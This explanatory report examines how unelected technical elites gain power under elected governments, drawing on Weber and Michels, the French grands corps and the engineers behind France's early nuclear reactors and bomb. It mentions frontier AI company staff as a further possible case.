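# Technical elites in power: France's state corps, Japan's ministries, Singapore's administrators, the European Commission and frontier AI staff

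## What is a technical elite, and when does it rule in a democracy?

A technical elite is a small group that holds public power because of its certified training or expertise rather than because it won an election. Its members may be engineers, statisticians, economists or general administrators. The credential, usually admission to a selective school or a pass in a hard examination, often matters more than the subject studied. Every modern state employs such people, but in a few states with elected governments, they have for decades decided much of what the state built, funded and allowed.

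France's grands corps are career bodies of engineers and administrators who remain members whatever post they hold. Japan's economic ministries tried to steer private firms through informal requests that the firms had no legal duty to follow. Singapore, whose status as a democracy is disputed, pays for selected students' studies, requires them to work for the government for a set period, and draws many of its top administrators from among them. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has wide legal powers although voters do not choose it directly.

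These four groups are useful to compare because each worked under or alongside elected politicians for decades, but their power had different sources. It rested on corps membership in France, informal influence in Japan, scholarships and promotion in Singapore, and treaty law in Brussels. Because all four were already well known for their power, they can show how experts come to rule but not how often it happens. The same tests apply to a newer candidate, frontier AI staff, meaning the researchers, engineers and policy employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models. They hold no public office, and it is an open question whether they belong with the other four.

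### Technocracy and delegation

Technocracy is government in which experts take decisions that politicians or voters would otherwise take. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* dates the word to 1919, the year the American economist Thorstein Veblen began arguing that a "soviet of technicians" should replace businessmen at the head of industry. In the 1930s a mass movement under the self-styled engineer Howard Scott also wanted to abolish political parties and money, and to hand the country to boards of experts. Few real engineers joined, and by the 1950s the movement had almost disappeared. The French, Japanese, Singaporean and European officials in this report proposed no such changes and left elected politicians in office, which makes the officials' power harder to see.

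Political scientists do not agree on who counts as a technocrat. *Technocratic government and economic policy* (Alexiadou 2018) found three substantially different definitions in use, and noted that people apply the label to unelected experts and also to Hillary Clinton, a former elected senator. *Defining and classifying technocrat-led and technocratic governments* (McDonnell and Valbruzzi 2014) dealt more narrowly with whole governments under technocrats, which it distinguished from ordinary party governments. Europe had a comparatively high number of these technocrat governments after the euro crisis began. A corps of permanent officials differs from them in that it ranks below the cabinet and stays in place longer.

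Delegation means giving someone else the authority to decide on one's behalf while keeping the right to take it back. Voters delegate to members of parliament, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, argued that parliamentary government, as a system of delegation, handles adverse selection, the risk of picking the wrong person for the job, fairly well. It handles moral hazard, the risk that a person behaves badly once in post and out of sight, less reliably. Both risks may be greater with permanent officials, who are screened neither by voters nor by a party career.

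### Weber on knowledge and secrecy

The classic argument that delegation goes wrong comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's essay *Bureaucracy*, published in the early 1920s. Weber argued that officials are trained, full-time and permanent, while the politician in charge of them comes from outside and has other things to do. The politician is therefore a "dilettante" facing an "expert". He thought this was true of any master, including a parliament, an elected president, a king and even a people who could vote in referendums.

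Surprisingly, absolute monarchs had the least control over their expert officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but the officials responsible for carrying them out ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. An absolute monarch hears only what his officials tell him. Weber observed that a constitutional king can control the experts better because criticism of them is at least partly public.

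Officials then widen the gap by hiding what they know and what they intend. Weber accepted that diplomacy and war need some secrecy, but officials extend it far beyond those fields. He called the "official secret" bureaucracy's own invention. When a parliament seeks information from its own experts or from interest groups, officials resist, because a poorly informed parliament is weak. Weber saw parliamentary investigation as one way for legislators to get the knowledge they lack. Germany later wrote it into law. *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, a commentary on a 2002 judgment, explains that both the Weimar and Bonn constitutions gave parliament a right to take evidence, with powers of compulsion normally reserved for criminal investigations.

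Finally, Weber argued that a trained bureaucracy lasts because chaos would follow if its officials stopped work, and nobody could quickly replace them. France changed rulers repeatedly after the First Empire, but he thought its machinery of power had stayed essentially the same.

Weber did not conclude from all this that officials always rule. He left open whether their power was growing everywhere. He also pointed out that a smoothly running administration will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying army need only replace the top officials. And he did not think being indispensable was enough to give officials power, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies and had no power at all.

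Weber added that one group, business people, knows more than officials do within its own line of trade. A miscalculation can destroy a firm, whereas an official suffers no consequences for an error in official statistics. Secrets are also safer in a company's books than in a ministry's files. Frontier AI staff work for companies, so if Weber was right, the knowledge gap between them and a government may be wider than the one between a minister and the ministry's own officials.

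### Michels on organisations

Robert Michels, a sociologist who had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, asked what happens inside organizations committed to equality. Michels, *Oligarchy* (1970), which consists of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, describes a sequence. Ten thousand members cannot meet and debate, so they choose delegates. As the work grows complicated, the delegates specialise and draw a salary. Members can no longer follow the detail and settle for summary reports. By then the leaders are hard to replace, and they begin to treat the office as their own property and to unite whenever the members are angry. Michels summarised this as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", where oligarchy means rule by a few.

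Michels drew some of his evidence from the Italian and German socialist parties. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned because the party's members disagreed with them over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them, and they returned stronger than before. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train its own officials. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work. He thought such schools were unintentionally creating an elite of cadets cut off from the workers they were meant to lead.

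Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) grants "at least a tendency" for professional functionaries to dominate large parties, which is a weaker claim than Michels's iron law. Michels himself conceded that members can replace one set of leaders with another, that wider education makes people better at controlling those above them, and that democracy remains the least of evils. The leaders he studied were also at least nominally elected, while career officials are not.

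Michels thought indispensability was a leader's main source of power, while Weber thought it proved little. Their disagreement matters for every case here. The most likely way to reconcile them is that the power depends on what the indispensable person is free to do. A party leader could threaten to resign, as can an engineer with good offers elsewhere, but a slave could not.

### The reply: politicians can watch and take power back

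In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argued against Weber, whom they read as equating delegation with abdication, or giving power away for good. They objected that legislatures almost never give up the right to reject what officials propose, or to reward and punish those officials. A legislature that keeps those rights loses control only if it cannot tell a helpful official action from a harmful one, so the dispute depends on whether legislators can learn enough to tell the difference.

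Legislators can learn by checking for themselves, asking the official, or listening to an informed outsider. Checking takes so much time that it defeats the purpose of delegating, the official may keep quiet, and the outsider may lie. On this account, legislators need to understand the motives of whoever is informing them more than the technical subject itself.

Lupia and McCubbins built a model to show when that is enough. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, and everyone prefers whatever falls closest to their own ideal point. Suppose a legislator's ideal is 0.3 and the existing policy is at 0.6. The legislator would welcome any new proposal between 0 and 0.6, but can't see where the official's proposal lies. An outsider who can see it, and whose ideal is 0.35, would welcome anything between 0.1 and 0.6. The two disagree only over proposals below 0.1, so the outsider's advice is very useful.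 If the outsider's ideal is 0.9 instead, the two disagree over every proposal, and the advice is useless unless lying carries a penalty.

In practice, politicians mostly wait for complaints. McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation* distinguishes "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarms", in which affected groups bring problems to them, and reports that the United States Congress usually relies on fire alarms. American law helps these groups raise the alarm. Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has required agencies to announce that they are considering a rule, take comments on it and link their decision to the evidence. Congress can block a rule it dislikes or refuse to fund it, and officials who expect this scale back their plans beforehand. But overturning a decision by statute normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to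 agree, so an agency that keeps just one of them content may be safe.

This is a good but conditional answer to the strong version of Weber's argument. In a second 1994 article, Lupia and McCubbins accepted that expertise combined with control over what comes to a vote can turn legislators into rubber stamps, but argued that outside experts can prevent this. The evidence comes largely from a legislature that has its own staff and is surrounded by many organised interests. If everyone able to judge a proposal belongs to the same corps as its author, legislators have no outside expert to warn them.

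### Advising and ruling

An engineer in a ministry can give expert advice without ruling. Suppose a minister has to protect a coastal town from floods. The engineer sets out three schemes with their costs and risks, and recommends a sea wall. The minister asks a university engineer for a second opinion, decides that the townspeople care more about their beach, and picks the scheme that the ministry's engineer liked least. The ministry's engineer then builds it.

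In a second case, the law is the same, but the engineer presents the sea wall as the only workable scheme. The minister's political staff cannot interpret the files containing the figures. The university engineer trained at the same school and hopes for a post that the ministry's engineers hand out. The minister signs, and so does the next minister, who is from the opposing party. The engineer has ruled, even though an elected politician still signs the order.

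### What accountability requires

Ruling experts might still have to answer for what they do. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a specific body that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which calls such a body a forum.

Each part rules something out. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular body has to read and judge them. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either, because accountability concerns what someone has already done. Nor is a hearing that could never lead to anything. The forum does not have to be the person's employer, and may be a court, an auditor or a professional association. It does not have to impose the penalty itself, since an auditor can expose waste and leave parliament to act. A penalty only has to be possible, and it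 can be as informal as a ruined reputation.

### Four tests

Weber, Michels and their critics between them suggest four questions to put to any group of experts.

1. Does the group choose its own members? Weber noticed that a monarch could easily replace inconvenient officials, because others were always waiting for promotion. That helps a political master less if the group decides who qualifies, since every replacement is then one of its own.
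2. Does it control key posts? Changing the people at the top is the simplest way to redirect an administration, and it fails if custom or law reserves those posts for members.
3. Does it settle important questions in practice? The name on the decree proves little. Better evidence is a case in which politicians wanted one thing, the experts wanted another, and somebody got their way.
4. Does it survive changes of government? Here it matters what survives. Officials who serve each new government faithfully are doing what a civil service is for. Officials whose preferred policy outlasts the voters' rejection of it are doing something else.

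The third question matters most, because a group may recruit its own members, fill the best offices and last a century while still following orders. It is also the hardest to answer, because ministers and experts often agree, and an outsider then cannot easily tell who persuaded whom.

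## How did the French state corps gain control of top posts?

Gervais, in *Former des hauts fonctionnaires techniques comme des managers de l'action publique*, describes two families of grands corps. The technical family, made up of the Mines and the Ponts et Chaussées (bridges and roads), recruits from the École polytechnique. The administrative family recruits from the École nationale d'administration (ENA). Its three members are the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft measures and judges disputes with the administration, the Cour des comptes, which audits public accounts, and the Inspection générale des finances, which checks how ministries spend their budgets. None of these five corps began as a governing body.

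The engineering corps came first, starting with the Ponts corps, which the crown created in 1716. Beaumont (2010), in *Le Corps des mines et la géologie, deux siècles de relations*, dates the first corps of royal mine inspectors to 1781. French kings claimed the right to decide who could dig for coal and metals, so they needed people who could recognise a competent operator. The Revolution nearly ended the inspectors' work, because landowners got their mining rights back in 1790 and 1791. The inspectors then had nothing to administer, and the state stopped paying them. The name "Corps des mines" apparently comes from a meeting they held at the time, when they feared disappearing.

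The Corps des Mines survived because France and its armies were short of metal. A law of 1810 confirmed the state's right to grant mining concessions and put the corps in charge of them. In 1805 the corps had only a council of three, twelve chief engineers and about twenty ordinary engineers. By then its recruits shared a school with the other engineering corps, the École polytechnique, founded in 1794. *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*, a study of French state engineers in the early nineteenth century, credits the school with giving state engineers a common identity they had lacked.

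Over the next century the Mines engineers took on steam engines, railways and metallurgy. Stoffaës, a senior member of the corps, explains in *Le rôle du Corps des Mines dans la politique industrielle française* (2011) that its role grew whenever war or economic crisis drew the state further into industry. After 1945 the government nationalised coal, gas and electricity, and often chose Mines engineers, whose predecessors had inspected the mines, to run the new companies.

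The government founded ENA in the same year. Until then, each administrative corps had held its own examination. ENA replaced these with a single examination, course and final class ranking, a model that Stoffaës traces to Polytechnique. The reformers wanted fairer recruitment, but the ranking also made the top corps even more attractive to ambitious students.

### Exit ranking and the choice of corps

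Students who are good at mathematics can spend two or three years in preparatory classes after secondary school, then sit the competitive examination for Polytechnique. The school ranks its students at the end of the course. Those who want to work for the state choose a corps in order of rank, so lower-ranked students must choose from the places left. ENA long used the same kind of exit ranking for its own graduates.

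Poirmeur, in *Les grands corps et l'alternance de 1981*, notes that the exit ranking ties the ranking of students to the ranking of the corps. The top students usually choose the corps with the best careers. Ministers and companies then want people from those corps because everyone knows they ranked highest. The careers therefore stay good, and the next year's top students make the same choice. This pattern continued even though a few highly ranked ENA students once rebelled and turned down the leading corps.

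Strictly speaking, new members chose their corps rather than the reverse. Any co-opting came later, when members helped one another get the top jobs.

The corps' small size added to their prestige. The Corps des Mines takes in 18 people a year, according to *Le Corps des mines*, a recent brochure from Mines Paris – PSL, which helps to train them. Ten come from Polytechnique, two from the Écoles normales supérieures (elite schools for research and teaching) and two from the Mines and Télécom engineering schools. The other four already have professional experience and join in the final year of training. The corps has about 1,200 members, 700 of whom work in the administration. It used to be smaller, but it now includes two former corps, for telecommunications and insurance supervision, according to Mines Paris – PSL's *Corps des Mines*.

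Training for the Corps des Mines lasts three years. Recruits spend ten months working for a company in France or nearby, then eleven months at another abroad, usually outside Europe. An experienced Mines engineer corresponds with each of them during both placements. An eight-month course on business and government follows. The corps's head of human resources then draws up the list of first posts, looking for jobs that suit both the government's priorities and the wishes of the class. A recruit in their twenties can expect to manage people or handle an important policy almost at once.

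### How members kept hold of the posts

The corps continues to manage its members' careers. Its personnel office advises and coaches them, keeps in touch with employers and maintains pools of candidates. The corps also has an alumni association. Writing in the mid-1980s, Poirmeur attributed the engineering corps' independence to their general councils, bodies of senior members inside the state from which a corps could run its own affairs and plan its expansion. The Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes were better protected, because judges are supposed to be independent of ministers.

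By law, most top jobs were not reserved for any corps, and a government could appoint whomever it liked to direct a ministry department, but custom narrowed the choice. Members of the Conseil d'État traditionally held three key posts close to the prime minister, including secretary general of the government. Mines engineers had their base in the Industry ministry, and in 1980 finance inspectors dominated the Finance ministry from the minister's staff down to the sub-directors. Poirmeur calls these reserved areas *chasses gardées*, or private hunting grounds.

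The quickest way to a directorship, the most powerful kind of administrative job, was through political work in a minister's private office. Every French minister has a personal staff, called a *cabinet*, and can appoint its members freely. *Politics, Power, and Bureaucracy in France* (Suleiman 1974) uses survey data and historical sources to study the highest officials and their relations with politicians. According to The New York Review of Books, its main point is that most leading civil servants left their ordinary duties to serve in these offices and were rewarded with a directorship after some years.

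Suleiman noted in an earlier review essay, *The French Bureaucracy and its Students* (1970), that ministers rarely took members of their ministry's own corps into their offices. One likely reason is that they wanted advisers whose careers did not depend on the directors they were supposed to watch. Finance was the exception, with inspectors working both in the minister's office and in the rest of the ministry.

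Lifelong membership mattered because so many members worked elsewhere on secondment without losing rank. Suleiman estimated that about a third of the Conseil d'État and two-thirds of the finance inspectors were away at any given time, and that many did little or no work for their corps throughout their careers. He compared the rank to a title. Kessler's *L'évasion des membres du Conseil d'État vers le secteur privé* likewise describes leaving the Conseil for outside posts as an established custom that does not break the legal tie. Unlike advisers from outside the civil service, those from a grand corps had a job to go back to when their minister fell, which took most of the risk out of political work.

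### Two careers

Pierre Guillaumat entered the Corps des Mines from Polytechnique and in 1944 took charge of the government's fuels directorate, which regulated the oil industry. In the 1950s he ran the atomic energy commission and built up the nuclear industry. General de Gaulle made him armed forces minister in 1958, although he had never won an election. He later merged several public oil companies into the group that became Elf-Aquitaine, one of the country's largest companies, and led it. He remained a Mines engineer throughout these thirty years, and according to Stoffaës, much of the corps worked on oil policy under him. Poirmeur reports that his fellow engineers rallied to protect him in the 1980s, when a scandal broke over the money Elf had spent on a worthless device for detecting oil from aircraft.

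Only the first half of Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's career was typical of a finance inspector. He attended both Polytechnique and ENA, joined the Inspection des finances and in the mid-1950s worked in the private office of Edgar Faure, a leading minister. He then won a seat in parliament in 1956 and became finance minister in 1962 and president in 1974. Inspectors often combined a post in the minister's office with a sub-directorate, then became full directors, and finished their careers there or at the head of a bank. Giscard had to win elections to rise further, so he is an unusual example of unelected power. Still, members of the grands corps held up to a quarter of the jobs in ministers' offices during his presidency.

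### How the Ponts engineers got their ministry

Officials' careers show who held the posts, but little about what a corps could achieve by acting together. The sociologists Jean-Claude Thoenig and Erhard Friedberg examined this in a 1970 case study of the creation of the Ministry of Equipment. An official history from the CGEDD, the environment ministry's inspectorate, sets out their argument.

In the early 1960s the Ponts engineers were powerful in the départements, where each chief engineer controlled local roads and public works and was almost a second prefect (the government's representative there). But the interesting new jobs in planning and coordination were in Paris, and other people were getting them. In 1963 a group of young engineers led by Georges Pébereau took over the corps's professional association, the PCM. They wanted to free members from running local services so that members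 could move into central government, public bodies and companies. They also wanted the corps to take over urban planning, which belonged to the much smaller Ministry of Construction.

The association was open about its ambitions. PCM (1968) described a conference in December 1963 as the moment when the corps resolved to break with routine and rethink its role in the nation. The engineers lobbied officials in both ministries. In September 1965 one of them, Émile Bideau, and an inspector from Construction sent the two ministers' offices a paper that proposed merging the ministries' local services. Another PCM report called the combined ministry "Equipment". The government created it in January 1966, with some 85,000 staff and more than a third of the state's capital spending. Pébereau joined the private office of the first minister, Edgard Pisani, and then headed the offices of the next three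 ministers.

Pisani had himself suggested the merger to de Gaulle in 1964 and 1965, so the idea did not come only from the corps. The political scientist Catherine Grémion explained the new ministry mainly by de Gaulle's wish for a strong, modern state and by Pisani's taste for merging services, as he had already done at Agriculture. The CGEDD treats this explanation and the corps' influence as complementary, and that seems right. The engineers had a plan ready when a minister wanted one, and no other group could offer the staff to carry it out.

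Their influence is clearer in who got the jobs. By 1967 Ponts engineers ran 72 of the 95 new departmental directorates. Engineers from the old Construction ministry ran 21, and the state's town planners ran two, although town planning was supposedly the point of the reform.

Thoenig later generalised from the Ponts in a 1973 book, arguing that a corps enjoys a "monopoly rent", an advantage that comes from keeping competitors out, and that its members try to preserve this and pass it on to new recruits. Friedberg and Dominique Desjeux, in an article on the Corps des Mines from the same period, paid more attention to what the state got in return. They described the corps as a pool of experts that any ministry could draw on. French ministries were badly compartmentalised, and colleagues who knew one another through the corps could coordinate work across them.

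### Public service or closed network?

Stoffaës is proud of the corps. He says it supplied governments with competent and disciplined officials, whatever their politics, and that the engineers' common schooling created trust between the state and industry. He also says the corps played a leading part in the nuclear programme and in building two big oil companies in a country with very little oil. He likens it to a UFO, recognising that foreigners wonder whether it is an administration, an elitist club or even a mafia.

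In his history, he admits that the state tried and failed to create a competitive computer industry. He also discusses Jean Bichelonne, a brilliant Mines engineer who became industry minister in the collaborationist Vichy government and agreed in 1943 to integrate French industry with Germany's. Louis Armand, from the same corps, organised resistance on the railways. Members of the corps held high office both under Vichy and after the Liberation, which fits Weber's view that a trained administration will work for whoever controls it.

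Critics of the corps object to how access to top posts works. *La mafia polytechnicienne*, a 1973 book quoted by Poirmeur, argued that every good job a member wins raises the standing of the whole corps, so members have a stake in one another's promotion. Cohen's *Formation, modèles d'action et performance de l'élite industrielle* describes how worries about French decline revived a debate over whether co-optation within grands corps "castes" had damaged industrial performance. A report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, still listed the posts reserved for the corps and the separation between corps among the problems of the senior civil service.

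Both sides may be right about the facts, since a person can be very able and also face little competition. They disagree about whether an equally good outsider could have got the job. Friedberg and Desjeux's findings make this harder to settle, because the coordination they described depended on the members being few and knowing one another. The state would have lost some of that coordination if it had opened up the corps.

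### When politicians overruled the corps

The left won power in 1981 for the first time since the Fifth Republic began in 1958. Many Socialists saw the grands corps as Giscard's people. Poirmeur used official directories and yearbooks to count how many members of five corps held senior posts in 1980 and 1985.

| Corps | Ministers' offices, 1980 → 1985 | Directorates, 1980 → 1985 | Sub-directorates, 1980 → 1985 |
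|---|---|---|---|
| Conseil d'État | 10 → 13 | 10 → 12 | 4 → 3 |
| Cour des comptes | 12 → 2 | 3 → 10 | 6 → 8 |
| Inspection des finances | 15 → 7 | 12 → 4 | 16 → 16 |
| Mines | 11 → 7 | 5 → 4 | 23 → 23 |
| Ponts et Chaussées | 11 → 11 | 15 → 9 | 50 → 53 |
| Total | 59 → 40 | 45 → 39 | 99 → 103 |

The corps' share of posts in the private offices fell more steeply than their numbers did, because the offices had nearly doubled in size. Forty corps members made up about 7% of the 538 staff. The finance inspectors did worst, losing the Treasury and tax directorates among others. Poirmeur suggests that they suffered from having no speciality, whereas almost every ministry has buildings and land and so can use a Ponts engineer. The inspectors did better in business, where the Inspection strengthened its position after the nationalisations of 1982.

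A determined government could take top posts away from a corps fairly quickly, but the number of sub-directors from the grands corps, one level down, hardly changed. The unwritten practice of reserving posts for corps members held best at that level, probably because few politicians cared who had those jobs.

Suleiman thought that the power of officials had little to do with ministerial stability, although the weak governments of the Fourth Republic (1946 to 1958) fell every few months. François Mitterrand, who was elected president in 1981, had written in the 1960s that the "technocrats" enjoyed their finest hour under the Fifth Republic, which had a strong executive. A strong president can give a corps a great deal to do, but can also replace its members, as Mitterrand's governments did.

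Decentralisation is a better test of who won the arguments, because the politicians wanted something that threatened the engineers. Laws of 1982 and 1983 moved powers from the state to elected local councils, and the Equipment administration faced losing many of its staff to them. The CGEDD's history describes the administration as hesitating between resistance and passivity. The government got its reform, but a compromise from 1984 saved the engineers' departmental directorates, which had to stop exercising power over the councils and start providing them with services.

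The administrative corps did not even have the final say over who joined them, because the government has a legal right to appoint some outsiders. In the mid-1980s it used this right to put a junior hospital manager, a personal friend of the prime minister, into the Cour des comptes. The court's first president, its seven chamber presidents and its chief prosecutor had all advised against him. The apparent favouritism shows why someone might want the corps to have the final say.

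Rivalry between the corps also helped ministers. The Mines and the Ponts competed for posts in the technical ministries, and in the 1960s the atomic energy commission and the state electricity company quarrelled over reactor designs until the government chose between them. A minister who doubted one group of engineers could get a second opinion from rivals who understood the subject and had reason to find fault. Such a rival is close to the informed outsider whom Lupia and McCubbins thought a legislator needs. But Poirmeur also observed that the corps' common interests softened their fights. A Mines engineer might well tell a minister that a Ponts engineer was wrong about a motorway, but was much less likely to suggest giving the job to someone from outside both corps.

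## How did engineers build national goals into French nuclear reactors?

Two state bodies led largely by corps engineers built France's first big nuclear reactors. The atomic energy commission (CEA), which Pierre Guillaumat ran for most of the 1950s, built three at Marcoule in the Rhône valley. The state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), built its own at Chinon on the Loire. Both used the same fuel and basic type of reactor, but the CEA's leaders wanted plutonium for a bomb that no government had yet ordered, while EDF wanted cheap electricity.

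The historian Gabrielle Hecht calls this kind of engineering technopolitics, meaning the design or use of a technology to carry out a political goal. Hunt's *The Radiance of France*, a review of Hecht's book of the same name, describes it more loosely as making technical decisions in light of non-technical considerations. Almost any public works project would fit that description, since someone has to decide what a bridge is for and how much to spend on it. Hecht's *Political Designs* (2019) makes the stronger claim that engineers can set national policy through a design while politicians are still avoiding the subject.

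### Electricity and plutonium from the same fuel

Fewer than one in a hundred atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, which can split when it absorbs a slow-moving neutron, giving off heat and more neutrons. In a gas-graphite reactor, blocks of graphite slow these neutrons so that they can split more uranium-235 and keep the reaction going. Carbon dioxide gas carries the heat to make steam for a turbine.

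Nearly all the other atoms are uranium-238. When one of these absorbs a neutron, it usually doesn't split, and it later turns into plutonium-239, the material for a bomb. The reactor therefore makes plutonium even if its owner doesn't want any. If the fuel stays in too long, some of the plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier forms that can split spontaneously, and a bomb containing too much of them might explode unpredictably. The CEA couldn't separate the different forms of plutonium, so it had to take the fuel out early. An electricity company would rather leave the fuel in to get as much heat from it as possible.

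France had plenty of natural uranium but no plant to enrich it (raise its share of uranium-235), and nobody would sell it enriched fuel. This is largely why the CEA's steering committee chose natural uranium as the fuel in 1951. To slow the neutrons, the committee chose graphite over heavy water, officially because heavy water was expensive and complicated to make. An engineer told Hecht that another reason was that many of the people with heavy-water experience were Communists, and some committee members wanted an easy way to keep them off a project that might lead to a bomb.

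### Marcoule

CEA engineers calculated that no fuel should stay in G2, the second Marcoule reactor, for more than 250 days. The reactor had 1,200 horizontal channels, each holding up to 28 short uranium rods. Shutting it down every 250 days to replace more than 30,000 rods would have taken far too long, so the CEA asked for a machine that could change them while the reactor was running. The contractor designed a loader with 56 tons of radiation shielding. It travelled across the reactor's face on a crane, locked onto one channel at a time and pushed the old rods out with new ones.

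Plutonium production took priority over electricity at the G2 reactor. EDF could attach a small generating plant, officially an "energy recuperation installation", provided it did not interfere with plutonium production. The CEA wanted to run G2 at full power constantly, even when the electricity grid could not take the output, so EDF had to add equipment to absorb the surplus heat. The CEA had also designed the aluminium fuel cans with little concern for high temperatures, which made the steam less useful. The plant produced 25 megawatts on good days.

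Guillaumat and Pierre Taranger, his head of industrial projects, chose the company they considered most advanced for each part of the reactor, regardless of cost. A large engineering firm from Alsace coordinated the work. For the most novel parts, a company agreed to build something that would do a certain job, without fixed specifications. Guillaumat and Taranger thought that French firms should not waste resources competing with one another, and that the firms would gain skills they could later use to export. Hecht sees this as the beginning of France's "policy of champions".

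### Chinon

EDF's engineers belonged mostly to the Ponts corps and the CEA's mostly to the Mines, which, according to Hecht, worsened relations between the two organisations. Parliament had created EDF in 1946 by nationalising private electricity companies. EDF had left-wing sympathies, and many of its engineers still distrusted private business. They insisted on coordinating the Chinon project themselves, dividing the reactor into parts and making companies bid against each other for each one. The more conservative CEA protected private firms from competition.

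EDF also had to worry about money. Critics had attacked the cost of its hydroelectric dams, and some of its own staff doubted that nuclear power would ever pay. When the CEA proposed a design for EDF1, the first Chinon reactor, that drew heavily on G2, EDF's engineers changed almost all of it.

| | G2, Marcoule | EDF1, Chinon |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Weapons-grade plutonium | Efficient electricity production |
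| Electrical output | 25 megawatts | 60 megawatts |
| Changing the fuel | While running | Only when stopped |
| Fuel channels | Horizontal, each with its own opening | Vertical, served by one arm from below |
| Gas pressure | 15 bars | 25 bars |
| Pressure vessel | Prestressed concrete | Steel |
| Heat exchangers | Outside the reactor building | Inside, next to the vessel |
| Contracts | Hand-picked companies | Competitive bids |

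The refuelling method is the best evidence for Hecht's argument. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* explains that gas-graphite reactors appealed to the CEA partly because operators could remove fuel while the reactors were running. EDF1 was also a gas-graphite reactor, but EDF chose a loader that worked only when the reactor was shut down. This loader was simpler and cheaper, and it limited how much weapons-grade plutonium the CEA could ask for.

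The pressure vessels reflected the CEA's and EDF's different ideas about industry. The CEA wanted prestressed concrete because France was ahead in it and the agency felt responsible for strengthening that lead. EDF calculated that cooling the concrete would use a tenth of the reactor's electricity, and it was happy to copy the steel vessels the British and Americans had already built.

Some of the differences can be explained without politics, though. EDF's engineers often assumed that their solutions had to differ from the CEA's, and much of the work was guesswork. By the mid-1960s they had found ways to use both concrete vessels and continuous refuelling in a reactor meant for electricity. *The technological priorities of French nuclear power*, an article in the physics magazine Reflets de la physique, also finds a link between civil and military aims in both institutions' reactors up to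 1970. Equipment is therefore little guide to its designers' politics unless there is also evidence of what they wanted it for, as there is with G2's loader.

### Who decided to build the bomb?

From the start, the CEA answered to no particular ministry and was free of the financial controls that applied to other state enterprises. Its first scientific head, the Communist physicist Frédéric Joliot, lost his job in 1950 after declaring publicly that he would not build a bomb. The following year the steering committee set a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years, without saying what the plutonium was for. No head of government had yet seriously considered a bomb, but almost everyone on the committee had the military possibilities in mind.

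Félix Gaillard, the elected politician who represented the government on the committee, took its plan to parliament in 1952. He talked about prestige and France's energy shortage but did not mention that the reactors could make weapons-grade plutonium. Communist deputies tried to add a clause committing France to peaceful uses. The other deputies dismissed this as propaganda, and parliament approved the money without discussing the military side.

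In late 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, held a series of meetings about a possible bomb. He asked which parts of the research were useful to the economy and which were purely military. He depended for the answer on his advisers, who included Guillaumat, the bomb's main supporter. They talked quietly in a corner of his office, then told him that nobody would be able to separate the two for another three years. Mendès-France let the research continue, and his government fell two months later.

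Gaillard, by then prime minister, finally ordered a bomb in April 1958, and France tested its first in February 1960. France could not have met that schedule without the Marcoule reactors. Hecht concludes that the bomb was "a process, not a decision", in which engineers and officials played a much bigger part than politicians.

That seems right about the timing, but it may understate the politicians' role. Gaillard had urged the CEA to be more ambitious when some of its scientists were hesitant. The Defence ministry agreed to pay for a third plutonium reactor, and the defence minister argued for a bomb in 1954. The engineers and a few sympathetic politicians went ahead while successive governments put off the choice without opposing them, and most of parliament knew little about it. By the time a prime minister approved the bomb, the slowest part of the work was nearly finished.

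### Why France gave up its own design

During the 1960s the military case for building more gas-graphite reactors weakened. Marcoule was already producing plutonium, and France had built a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. American companies were selling light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to slow neutrons and carry away heat. These reactors need enriched fuel, and operators must shut them down to refuel, so they are much less convenient for making weapons-grade plutonium.

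EDF came to prefer American light-water reactors because it expected them to produce cheaper electricity, while the CEA defended the French type. President de Gaulle sided with the CEA because he did not want France to depend on American technology and fuel. He resigned in April 1969, and that November the government of his successor, Georges Pompidou, chose light water for future power stations. CEA employees went on strike in protest. The first of the new reactors, at Fessenheim in Alsace, used a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse.

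The choice of reactor design is better evidence of political control than anything in the history of the French bomb. The experts disagreed, and the president of the day decided. EDF's engineers had wanted to switch designs for some time, but they got their way only after de Gaulle left office.

### The programme of 1974

The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and France imported nearly all of its oil. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that France would greatly speed up nuclear building and order thirteen reactors in two years. The plan drew on advice from PEON, a government commission on nuclear energy. PEON had never been very independent. When it approved the first long-term reactor plan in the mid-1950s, its members included senior engineers and managers from EDF and the CEA, which had written the plan.

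The programme began without a vote in Parliament. Deputies debated energy policy in May 1975, when EDF was already placing orders. People living near a proposed site could object at a local inquiry, but the inquiry had no power to reconsider the national plan.

In the forum.lu interview *Le rayonnement de la France* (2015), Hecht says that some residents near nuclear sites in the 1950s welcomed the economic activity, while others were sceptical and clashed with the experts from Paris. An organised environmental movement emerged in the 1970s and opposed the Fessenheim plant in particular. Protesters won one clear victory in 1981, when the newly elected François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany but kept most of the nuclear programme.

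In 1974 the engineers were largely carrying out a policy that political leaders wanted. Ministers had an obvious reason to reduce oil imports, and they announced the plan openly. The engineers' power came mostly from advising the government. A government that consults the nuclear industry about energy is likely to hear much more about reactors than about insulation, and the French state had no comparably powerful body at the time to argue for building more slowly or using less electricity.

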